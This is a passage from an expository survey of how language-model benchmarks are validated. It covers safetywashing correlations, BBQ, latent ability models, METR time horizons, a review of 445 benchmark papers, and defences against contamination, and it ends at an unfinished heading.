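Benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were also slightly more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other kinds of safety benchmark. The average difference was only 0.04, but it is consistent with an earlier, stronger result. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score. To produce this score, they tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. They then calculated each safety benchmark's rank correlation with the capability score, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

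| Safety benchmark | What it covers | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

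The capability benchmarks correlated with the general score at 0.62 to 0.90, so by this measure TruthfulQA was an ordinary capability test. Around half of the safety benchmarks followed general capability in this way. A developer could train a larger model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice.

Sometimes the scoring rule is responsible. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it always states the same confidence $c$ and is right with frequency $p$. Its Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, is then

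$$(p-c)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first part of the Brier score is about calibration. A model with 60% accuracy and 60% confidence in every answer scores 0.24, while one with 95% accuracy and 95% confidence scores about 0.05. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one gets a much better (lower) score. Across the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955. With a measure that keeps only the calibration part, the correlation was 0.201.

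Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability does not show that a safety benchmark is good, since random numbers would also have a low correlation. A high correlation also does not prove that a benchmark measures the wrong thing, because some safety properties may really improve as models become more capable. In that case the score is still valid, but it is poor evidence that a particular safety technique worked.

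### Does BBQ measure bias?

BBQ, a question-answering benchmark about social stereotypes, is a particularly important case because developers use it so much. Desai and colleagues found only one bias benchmark, BBQ accuracy, in the release documents for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

To find out whether a benchmark has the right label, they used a relabelling test. It takes the benchmark's average correlation with the group it might belong to and subtracts its average correlation with the rest of its current group:

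$$R = \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{alternative}} - \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{current}}$$

The bars mean an average over benchmarks, and the test ignores the sign of each correlation. A positive $R$ means the alternative label fits better. For BBQ accuracy, with reasoning as the alternative to bias, $R$ was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

For example, the passage in one test item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", which is correct because the passage doesn't say who is strong. A model biased toward treating men as stronger will choose John, but so might a model that misreads the passage or tends to pick a person even when the evidence is missing. Accuracy counts these errors the same way, whatever their cause.

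Other BBQ items include the missing information, so a model can find the answer in the text. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both kinds of item. This may matter a lot, because Ren and colleagues had reported the two kinds separately and found a correlation with general capability of 0.77 for items that contain the answer and −0.37 for the ambiguous ones. They used older models and may have scored them differently, but the contrast suggests that much of BBQ's link with reasoning comes from items close to ordinary reading comprehension. A developer who reports only the average hides this difference. BBQ also has a separate bias score, meant to show the direction of the errors.

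Desai and colleagues based their hypothesis about BBQ on an earlier analysis of other models, in which Burnell and colleagues had grouped it with reasoning tests. The result is fairly strong because the hypothesis did not come from the data used to test it. The result for DecodingTrust-Fair is weaker. That benchmark's items describe a person's race, gender, age and education, and the model has to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000. The benchmark penalises differences in predictions between groups. It was more closely related to knowledge than to bias ($R = 0.14$, interval 0.05 to 0.24), but the researchers chose to test this because they had seen the pattern in the same correlations, so the test was bound to look favourable.

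Benchmark scores were also negatively related to knowledge. A model that knows more about real income inequality may predict larger gaps and get a worse score. "Knowledge" is therefore a poor name for the benchmark, even though it does better than the original label in the relabelling test. The test can show that a label fits badly, but researchers have to read the items to find out why.

As a check, the researchers applied the test to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark whose label they had no reason to doubt. Every capability label fitted the benchmark worse than its own label did, with $R$ between −0.62 and −0.52.

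They also repeated the study separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Eight of the nine main findings held in both groups, and the check on OR-Bench gave a result in the same direction but with less certainty. So weak older models don't explain the findings, though the sample does not include the strongest models of late 2026.

### One general ability or several?

If scores on nearly all capability benchmarks rise together, the benchmarks may measure one general ability, or the shared factor may mostly reflect model size. Ilić and Gignac drew roughly the first conclusion from 591 language models, calling the main factor "Artificial General Ability". Kearns (2025) suspected the second in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

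The usual latent factor model is the reflective model with several constructs at once:

$$x = Lf + e$$

- $x$ is the list of a model's benchmark scores.
- $f$ is its list of unobserved abilities, or factors.
- $L$ is a table of loadings, which give the strength of each ability's effect on each score.
- $e$ is the error specific to each benchmark.

If two mathematics benchmarks measure the same ability, both should load highly on the same factor, and a history quiz should load less highly on it.

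Kearns added the model's size, measured by its number of parameters $n$, as an influence on the abilities:

$$f = w\log n + \epsilon$$

Here $w$ is the effect of size on each ability, and $\epsilon$ is the part of each ability that size does not explain. The other addition was to relate abilities to scores with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, because a multiple-choice score cannot exceed 100% and rarely falls far below the level of guessing.

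The data came from a public leaderboard and covered 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from logical deduction to recognising sarcasm. In the usual model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. With both additions, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them as something like simple parsing, reasoning with some common sense, and keeping track of many steps.

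The S-shaped curve alone gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so taking size into account made little difference to it. Adding size improved two measures that balance fit against complexity but made several other measures of fit slightly worse. The claim that the general factor is an illusion produced by size is therefore too strong. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task's scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tasks still had a lot in common. Even if size caused all of the similarity between tasks, larger models could still have more of a real general ability.

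Kearns then tested whether the abilities could predict results on a new task. In each round, the method estimated abilities from 18 tasks, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to fit the relationship between those abilities and scores on the 19th, and predicted the other models' scores on it. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that uses principal components and 3.561 for model size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant ($p = 0.637$), and about 70% of it came from one task, in which models work out when in the day a person could have done something. Kearns's approach is a sensible way to investigate how many abilities a set of benchmarks measures, but this experiment does not show that it predicts scores better than the principal-components method.

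Many of the 4,395 models remaining in Kearns's analysis may also be variants of one another, in which case they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Ilić and Gignac had cut a similar list from 3,862 to 591, partly to remove redundant entries, while Kearns removed only 181, all for missing results.

### What a correlation can and cannot show

If two bias benchmarks barely correlate, one of them may have wrong answer keys or an unreliable judge. Noise alone can also produce a low correlation. Two benchmarks that each have a reliability of 0.5 should correlate at no more than about 0.5, even if they measure exactly the same thing. A developer can check for both problems by repeating the tests and reading a sample of the items.

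The construct may instead be formative, in which case two good refusal benchmarks could disagree because they cover different kinds of request. Desai and colleagues accept this and do not treat weak correlations between safety benchmarks as proof of poor construction.

A weak correlation can also mean that the developers defined the concept differently. DecodingTrust-Fair penalises models for treating groups differently, while another benchmark that Desai and colleagues labelled "bias" rewards models for doing so when the context calls for it. A model that does well on one could reasonably do badly on the other, and statistical tests can't show which definition is right. For the second benchmark, the researchers also instructed models to ignore protected characteristics, such as race. This conflicts with what the benchmark is meant to measure, so its results may partly reflect the instruction.

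Strong correlations can mislead too, because a dominant general ability can hide differences in what benchmarks measure. Suppose that general ability accounts for 81% of the variance in each benchmark's scores, a specific ability for 9% and error for 10%. Two reasoning benchmarks share both abilities, so they correlate at 0.90. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark share only general ability, so they correlate at 0.81. With 53 models, it would be easy to miss that difference. If researchers could remove general ability from the scores, the two reasoning benchmarks would correlate at $0.09/0.19 \approx 0.47$, and the reasoning and knowledge benchmarks at zero.

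This seriously limits the finding about knowledge and reasoning. The openly available models in Desai and colleagues' sample ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so general ability was likely to dominate the results. The researchers did not correct for this, but they suggest that future studies do so by removing the first principal component. Future studies could also look for differences using a group of models of similar strength, which would be closer to the choice that most buyers face.

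### Why totals are not enough

Total scores can suggest that two benchmarks measure much the same thing even when item-level results suggest that they measure separate abilities. For example, CALM, a bias benchmark, had a fairly high rank correlation (0.57) with a benchmark for matching database records. But the item-level results showed a gain of 0.063 from treating the abilities as separate, about as large as the average gap between refusal and over-refusal.

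*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from bAbI. One bAbI task is meant to test basic deduction. For example, given that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, a model must say what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped items by which models got them right and found three clusters, which mostly corresponded to different correct answers. One contained only items with the answer "sheep", and another contained 326 items with the answer "wolf" and three with "cat". If the task measured deduction alone, the animal in the answer should not affect which models get an item right. Some models apparently preferred certain animals, perhaps because wolves are the obvious thing to be afraid of, and an overall accuracy figure could not have revealed this.

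Individual faulty items also show up in such data. A simple check is to correlate models' scores on one item with their totals on all the others. For one MMLU item, the correlation was 0.84, so strong models usually got it right and weak ones usually did not. Other items had correlations near zero or negative, which means that models with better overall results did no better on them, or did worse. Such an item may have a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question. It may also be sound, like those in the asthma questionnaire, so developers should read it before deleting it.

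The paper proposes that anyone who publishes benchmark results should also release, wherever it is legal and ethical:

- the content of each item
- the test conditions, including the exact input and the model's settings
- the model's response to each item
- the score for each response.

It also recommends a common format, because researchers must now collect and convert results from many sources before comparing them. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, and correlations between models' rankings would be very uncertain for the datasets with only 11.

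A shared archive would greatly reduce the computing needed for the tests in this section. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on H200 AI chips. They have released their data, so the developer of a new bias benchmark could now run it on some of the same models and compare the results with the existing ones. According to the paper on standard releases, evaluators already have the responses, so the extra work is mostly converting, checking and uploading them. Someone would still have to maintain the archive.

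Published items may end up in training data, but the paper argues that openness also helps developers filter them out and helps outsiders investigate suspected leaks. The filtering depends on developers wanting to do it. The paper more convincingly suggests keeping some items back, giving access only to verified researchers, or delaying publication. Researchers could calculate rank correlations and compare shared and separate abilities using only scores listed under anonymous item numbers. But to explain the clusters in bAbI, the researchers had to look at the answers themselves and see that they were animals.

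## Which claims does a benchmark score support?

Scores on a benchmark that does not measure reasoning may still be good evidence of something else. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) therefore ask whether a score supports a particular claim. The same scores can be strong evidence for a modest claim but weak evidence for an ambitious one.

They distinguish between measurements, evaluations and claims, which people tend to confuse. A *measurement* assigns a value to some property of a system, such as an accuracy of 87%. An *evaluation* interprets that value in a specific setting, for instance as accuracy on competition mathematics. A *claim* is an assertion based on that evaluation, such as that the model reasons well. In another of their examples, researchers count a model's harmful answers, and the count becomes an evaluation of medical safety if the questions were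 requests for medical advice. A hospital might then claim that the model is ready for patients, which could be false even if the count is accurate.

A claim can be about a construct or about a *criterion*, which is something that people can measure directly. Accuracy on the exercises in a particular linear algebra textbook is a criterion, because anyone can set the exercises and mark the answers. Mathematical reasoning is a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues ask three questions about any claim:

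1. Is it about a criterion or a construct?
2. Is it about the same property that the researchers measured?
3. If the properties differ, does the score support the claim directly, or only through some construct that connects them?

The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the stronger the evidence has to be.

### From olympiad problems to algebra, and to reasoning

Suppose a system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately. One person concludes that it can also solve textbook linear algebra exercises, and another concludes that it can reason about mathematics at the level of a human expert.

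The claim about algebra concerns a criterion other than olympiad accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues think the inference may be reasonable because olympiad problems often involve advanced undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. This reason is doubtful because the olympiad is a competition for school students, who can solve its problems without university mathematics. A developer could easily get better evidence by giving both tests to 20 models and checking whether those with higher olympiad scores also do better on the exercises. If they do, the olympiad score has *criterion validity* for this purpose, even if nobody knows why the two scores are related. The check would be uninformative if all 20 models got nearly every exercise right, because their exercise scores would barely differ.

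The developer could also set the exercises. Salaudeen and colleagues say measuring the object of a claim directly is ideal, and doing so here would probably take less time than the comparison.

An olympiad score alone does not show that a system has human-level reasoning, which also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking. Olympiad problems provide little evidence about these abilities. Someone who claims human-level reasoning needs content, convergent and discriminant evidence, for example that the scores do not simply reflect familiarity with similar problems. The system may well reason at that level, and other evidence may show it.

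### Three claims from one benchmark

Salaudeen and colleagues work through a longer example with GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with full use of the web and more than half an hour per question. The researchers graded three claims on five kinds of validity, using only the evidence in the GPQA paper. One of the five, *external validity*, is about whether a result holds under other conditions.

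| Validity | Accurate on graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | Accurate on graduate-level questions in specialised sciences | Has general reasoning abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Reasonable | Caution | Caution |
| Criterion | Reasonable | Caution | Insufficient |
| Construct | Reasonable | Caution | Insufficient |
| External | Reasonable | Caution | Insufficient |
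| Consequential | Caution | Caution | Caution |

The multiple-choice claim concerns the property that GPQA measures, so construct validity is not an issue. Its support depends on whether the questions cover the three sciences properly and whether the result would hold on similar tests. Experts wrote the questions, and the gap between experts' and outsiders' scores suggests that answering them requires specialised knowledge. Salaudeen and colleagues would still like to see the questions mapped onto subfields, since the selection process may have left some subfields out, and the scores compared with those on other science tests. They urge caution about consequences because readers may mistake a high score for scientific expertise.

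Dropping "multiple-choice" and "these three" makes the claim much harder to support. The claim then also covers fields such as medicine and engineering, and questions without a list of answers. A model that can recognise a correct answer might not be able to produce it. The researchers suggest comparing GPQA scores with results on real graduate assessments, including written papers and oral defences. If GPQA scores predicted those results well enough, nobody would need to settle which construct explains the connection.

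The GPQA paper doesn't establish that its scores measure general reasoning, because it neither compares the benchmark with dedicated reasoning tests, such as the logic questions in law school admissions, nor offers a way to separate reasoning from recall. The gap between experts' and outsiders' scores isn't enough, since a test of pure knowledge would produce one too. Desai and colleagues later found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models in much the same way, which suggests that the missing evidence would be hard to get.

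Some claims depend on more than one construct. To claim from a GPQA score that a model can diagnose patients accurately, one would have to argue that the score reflects scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning goes with medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning produces correct diagnoses. This argument requires what Cronbach and Meehl called a *nomological network*, a map of how constructs relate to each other and to observations. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI research lacks an explicit one. Without it, a developer who wants to know how well a model diagnoses patients should test that directly.

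The researchers acknowledge that the grades in the table are their judgement. There is no rule for converting evidence into "caution" or "insufficient", so another team might grade differently. The lists of missing evidence are more useful, because a benchmark's author can use them to decide what to do next. The distinction between criteria and constructs is also less sharp than it looks. Even "specialised sciences" has to be systematised before it can be measured, because someone must decide which sciences count.

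### Can a failed benchmark still be useful?

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that even if GPQA does not measure reasoning, its scores can still support a narrower claim. Their other case study, ImageNet, is a more convincing example. Labelling photographs is poor evidence of overall visual understanding because it doesn't test abilities such as spatial reasoning. But models that do well on ImageNet often do well on other image collections and in practical uses such as identifying wildlife. The narrower claim that ImageNet scores predict success at classifying images is therefore useful and well supported.

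Salaudeen and colleagues also allow people to start from existing results and work back to the claims those results can support, which reverses the order that Wallach and colleagues recommend. Salaudeen and colleagues allow this because nobody can build a new benchmark for every claim, and the people who make claims often didn't build the benchmark.

Choosing a claim after seeing the scores is risky because some claim will always fit. The ImageNet claim avoids this risk because researchers tested it on other images. A developer can also state the narrow claim in a technical report and the broad one in its marketing. Salaudeen and colleagues reproduce a 2024 example in which Anthropic presented GPQA as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. Their framework can show what is wrong with that label, but only if someone applies it to the announcement as well as to the paper.

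They would also require stronger evidence where a mistake could do more harm. Evidence that a model can reason may be strong enough for using it in a puzzle game but far too weak for using it to decide which patients to treat first.

### Is validity a property of the test?

All of this assumes that validity is a property of claims, which is disputed. Messick attached validity to the interpretation and use of scores, as do the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional bodies. Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, "GPQA is valid" is incomplete because it leaves out what the scores are supposed to show.

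In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued instead that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer fits this definition because temperature exists and makes the liquid inside expand. In their view, its validity doesn't depend on how people use the readings or on any harm that results.

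The developer of a mathematical reasoning benchmark would have quite different work to do under the two views. Under the *Standards*, the developer would list the intended uses, collect evidence for each, and consider the effects of each use. A company that wants a tutor needs to know whether models with higher scores give pupils better explanations. Evidence about tutoring would not help a regulator who might use the same score to help decide whether a model poses a systemic risk, a purpose for which the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks. Anyone who later found a new use would need new evidence.

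Under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the author would have to say what reasoning is in a language model, argue that models have it, and show that it produces the scores. A list of uses would be irrelevant. Correlations with other benchmarks would not be enough, because two scores can rise together for many reasons. One option is to run experiments. Training a copy of a model in a way that should improve only its reasoning should raise the score, while changing the names and numbers in the problems, which should make no difference to reasoning, should leave it about the same. Meeting this definition is difficult, mainly because researchers do not agree on what reasoning would be in a language model.

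The views differ most clearly in two cases. An olympiad score that predicts textbook accuracy for unknown reasons could be valid for that use under the *Standards*, but it does not meet the causal definition. A formative safety score adds up results on privacy, weapons and insults, which no single attribute causes. It is therefore not a valid test of "safety" under the causal definition, though it could still be a helpful summary.

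Salaudeen and colleagues reject the causal definition because it leaves out how people use scores to make decisions. They also only partly agree with Messick, who treated every kind of validity as part of construct validity. They side with Lissitz and Samuelsen (2007), who argued that the evidence a test needs depends on its purpose and may not include evidence of construct validity.

That seems right for someone buying a model, who needs reliable predictions whatever explains them. But a prediction that nobody can explain may fail without warning, for example if developers start training on olympiad problems and scores rise while textbook accuracy does not. Someone who says that a model *reasons* is also making a claim about what produces its answers, and needs something close to the evidence that Borsboom and colleagues ask for, whichever definition of validity that person prefers.

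### What does a time horizon show?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure called the 50% *time horizon*, which people use to support both narrow and broad claims. The measure, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. A modelling note from METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate $p$ as

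$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and $\beta = 1$. Its 80% horizon is 2.5 hours, and the curve puts its 98% horizon at about 12 minutes. The 12 minutes is an extrapolation. According to a January note on the method's limitations, by one of its main authors at METR (2026), measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every range of lengths.

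The hours describe how difficult the tasks are for people. They are not how long the agent works, which is usually much less.

The claim closest to the measurement is that this model would succeed at about half of METR's own 10-hour tasks, because it concerns the same criterion that METR measured. The error can still be large. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. "Half" is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

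Measuring longer time horizons requires longer tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

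METR's time horizon results support claims about the trend better than claims about any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised individual models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift those horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, that could change the doubling time too, but this possible bias remains untested.

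Many readers take the trend as a measure of a construct, the general ability to develop software. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, propose five questions for that reading:

- Do the tasks represent real ones?
- Can one number for each task's difficulty and one for each AI's ability describe the results well?
- Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and did METR measure it well?
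- Does human time predict how difficult a task is for an AI?
- Does an equal step in human time always mean an equal step in difficulty?

They tested only the last two and assumed favourable answers to the others. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, the time a task took humans predicted its difficulty for AIs well overall, but tasks that took humans between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects older models, since recent models have horizons well above that range. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that human time will predict difficulty equally well for longer tasks.

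The boldest readings of the chart are about jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR does not claim this, and its pages give several reasons why the measure can't show it. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. A "2-hour task" would take a new hire or freelancer 2 hours, but someone who already knows the project may be faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Horizons also vary between fields. The January note reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, so a 10-hour horizon would become 6 to 15 minutes.

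In some kinds of work, a horizon may not mean much. Nguyen and Fithian cite research by Mertens and colleagues in which how long tasks take humans poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If models fail short tasks about as often as long ones, their success rate doesn't fall to half at any particular task length.

METR's November update also included some work that is harder to score. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on checkable tasks is not evidence of equal skill at work that is harder to score.

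Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because METR did not measure these horizons, the comparison is stronger evidence against applying the trend to real research than against the measure itself.

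Benchmark scores can also lead readers to underestimate agents. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take more than 8 hours. Agents have also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. These projects were very well specified, and the agents did better on them than a naive reading of their time horizons would suggest.

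A company that wants to know how much time an agent would save its programmers needs a different study. The January note describes one that would record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves when they do such tasks with an AI.

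## What do benchmark papers leave unsaid, and which checklists address it?

To judge a claim about a score, readers need information that only the benchmark's developers can provide, such as how they chose the items. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how much of this information developers publish. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers that each introduced a new language model benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

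### How the review worked

The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". Many of these only reported results on existing benchmarks, so the researchers had a small language model, GPT-4o mini, screen the titles and abstracts. It removed 1,251 papers that did not introduce a benchmark, 92 that needed something other than text or images, and 324 that were mainly about something else. The experts then excluded 77 of the remaining 522 by hand.

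To test the automatic screening, the researchers sorted 50 of the 2,189 papers themselves. The screening had kept eight of the nine relevant ones. At that rate it would have lost about 55 relevant papers in total, though nine papers are far too few for a good estimate.

The sample ends in 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialised venues such as medical journals. It therefore reflects academic practice before most of today's benchmarks for AI agents existed.

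One expert read each paper and recorded how its authors defined the construct, chose and scored the items, and supported their claims. The resulting dataset covers 21 questions. For a random 46 papers, a second expert repeated the work. Bean and colleagues measured agreement on 30 coded fields with the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

This works like Cohen's kappa, with $p_o$ again the observed agreement, but sets the agreement expected by chance to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of possible answers. The average across questions was a modest 0.524. Reviewers nearly always agreed on whether a benchmark was publicly available (0.939), but agreed much less on several of the questions behind the main findings.

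| Finding | Share | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| The paper defines what it measures | 78.2% of papers | 0.073 |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of papers with a definition | 0.317 |
| Items come only from convenience samples | 12.3% of papers | 0.122 |
| Items come partly from convenience samples | a further 27.0% of papers | 0.122 |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% of papers | not reported |
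| The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of papers | 0.305 |

The first row is the least certain because two reviewers agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether a paper defined its construct. They would have agreed about 66% of the time if each had said "yes" at random to 78% of papers. They probably had different ideas of what counts as a definition, the same problem the review found in the benchmarks.

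### What the figures mean

The 47.8% with contested definitions is a share of only the papers that give a definition, so it comes to about 37% of all papers. Adding the 21.8% with no definition gives about 59%. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) is therefore right to report that more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none. But the split between contested and widely agreed definitions is uncertain, because the review's appendix counts 225 contested constructs and 203 widely agreed ones, which would make contested constructs the majority.

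A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault, since a definition of "harmlessness" counts as contested even if the paper chooses one meaning and states it clearly. Papers that give no definition are more worrying.

Convenience sampling means using whatever data is easy to get, and 39.3% of the papers relied on it at least partly. The review's recommendations mention only the 27.0% figure, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, repeats it.

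The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the press release for the review, warns that without statistics, reported differences between models could be due to chance. Some could, but *EvalSafetyGap* rightly adds that not all of them are noise. A gap of 30 points on 1,000 independent items is convincing without a formal test. The review's most quoted conclusion is that almost every paper has a weakness in at least one area, and much of that is because 84% of papers lack statistics.

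The standard for "evidence of construct validity" was low. A paper could meet it by using realistic tasks, or by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs. Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2% of papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. According to the appendix, most of these (119 papers) qualified because the reviewer considered the benchmark itself realistic, and only 23 made an actual comparison.

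Reviewers judged the claims consistent with the paper's own definition in 435 papers and inconsistent in only 18, and they agreed well on this question (0.854). This may be because exaggerated claims appear mostly outside the papers, for instance in product announcements, or because the definitions are broad enough to permit almost any claim.

### Eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, with a checklist of 28 items. Each is meant to prevent a particular failure:

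- *Define the phenomenon*, their word for the construct. Otherwise readers cannot tell what a score covers. If experts disagree about the term, authors can at least say what they exclude, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. They should also measure any separate parts of the construct separately.
- *Measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon.* A model may solve a logic puzzle but lose the mark for breaking a formatting rule. About a fifth of the benchmarks required structured output such as JSON, a strict data format. Developers can test formatting skill by itself or let the model try again.
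- *Construct a representative dataset for the task.* Items from a convenient source may all share some accidental feature. AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A high score there says little about problems with larger numbers.
- *Acknowledge limitations of reusing datasets.* A new benchmark can inherit the faults of an old one, and 42.6% of the papers reused data from existing benchmarks. Authors should explain what they changed and compare scores on both versions. Human exams need checking too. *BenchMarker* (2026) surveyed 39 papers that released multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control, in several cases because the authors had assumed that exam questions were sound.
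- *Prepare for contamination.* A model may recall an answer that it was supposed to work out.
- *Use statistical methods to compare models.* Without them, authors may present noise as a ranking. This recommendation also covers human raters, because different groups of people can disagree about what is harmful.
- *Conduct an error analysis.* Models may be failing for reasons unrelated to the construct. If most wrong answers on a reasoning test come from misread tables, the benchmark is partly a test of reading tables.
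- *Justify construct validity.* Otherwise readers have to guess why these items and this scoring rule should reveal anything about the construct. Authors should give their reasons at each step from the definition to the final claim, and compare their benchmark with similar ones.

Bean and colleagues do not expect a benchmark to satisfy every item. They suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for each skipped item. *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, an article for a general audience by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, quotes an academic reviewer who called the recommendations, in some sense, "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper".

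### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's items, or something close to them, appear in a model's training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, so a benchmark published online may end up in the next model's training set. The model can then answer correctly from memory.

Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have leaked. Model A trained on them and gets all 300 right, along with 60% of the other 700, so it scores 72% overall. Model B has seen none of the items and scores 66%. A scores six points higher, although B is better at questions it has not seen. Repeated runs would not reveal the problem, because the error is systematic.

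The leaked text may be a partial answer, a discussion of a similar problem, or the exam that the benchmark's questions came from, rather than the item itself. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower process that needs no leak. When a benchmark becomes popular, model developers keep the training methods that raise scores on it, so their methods become specialised to that benchmark.

One of several partial defences is a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters that benchmark developers put in every file. Model developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it, and outsiders can test whether a model reproduces it. As Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) point out in *BetterBench*, a framework for assessing benchmarks, nobody can force model developers to do the filtering. The string also doesn't help if someone copies a question into a forum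 post without it.

Benchmark developers can also encrypt the test files and publish the key. This stops ordinary web crawlers from reading them, but not a person who wants the answers. Compressing the files instead is less safe because some crawlers unpack them automatically.

Another defence is to keep some items private and compare scores on the public and private sets. In the example, Model A would fall from 72% to about 60% on the private items, while B would stay near 66%. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment banking work, has additional private tasks for this purpose, made by the same process as the public ones. The comparison works only if both sets are equally difficult, since a drop could otherwise mean that the private items are harder.

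Developers can have a program generate new items instead of using fixed ones. This makes memorising answers much less useful, but it also makes scores harder to compare from one year to the next.

Bean and colleagues call contamination "basically inevitable", because training datasets are too large to clean thoroughly. An author can seldom promise that a benchmark is free of contamination, but can report which checks they made, on which models and when.

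### The checklist applied to GSM8K

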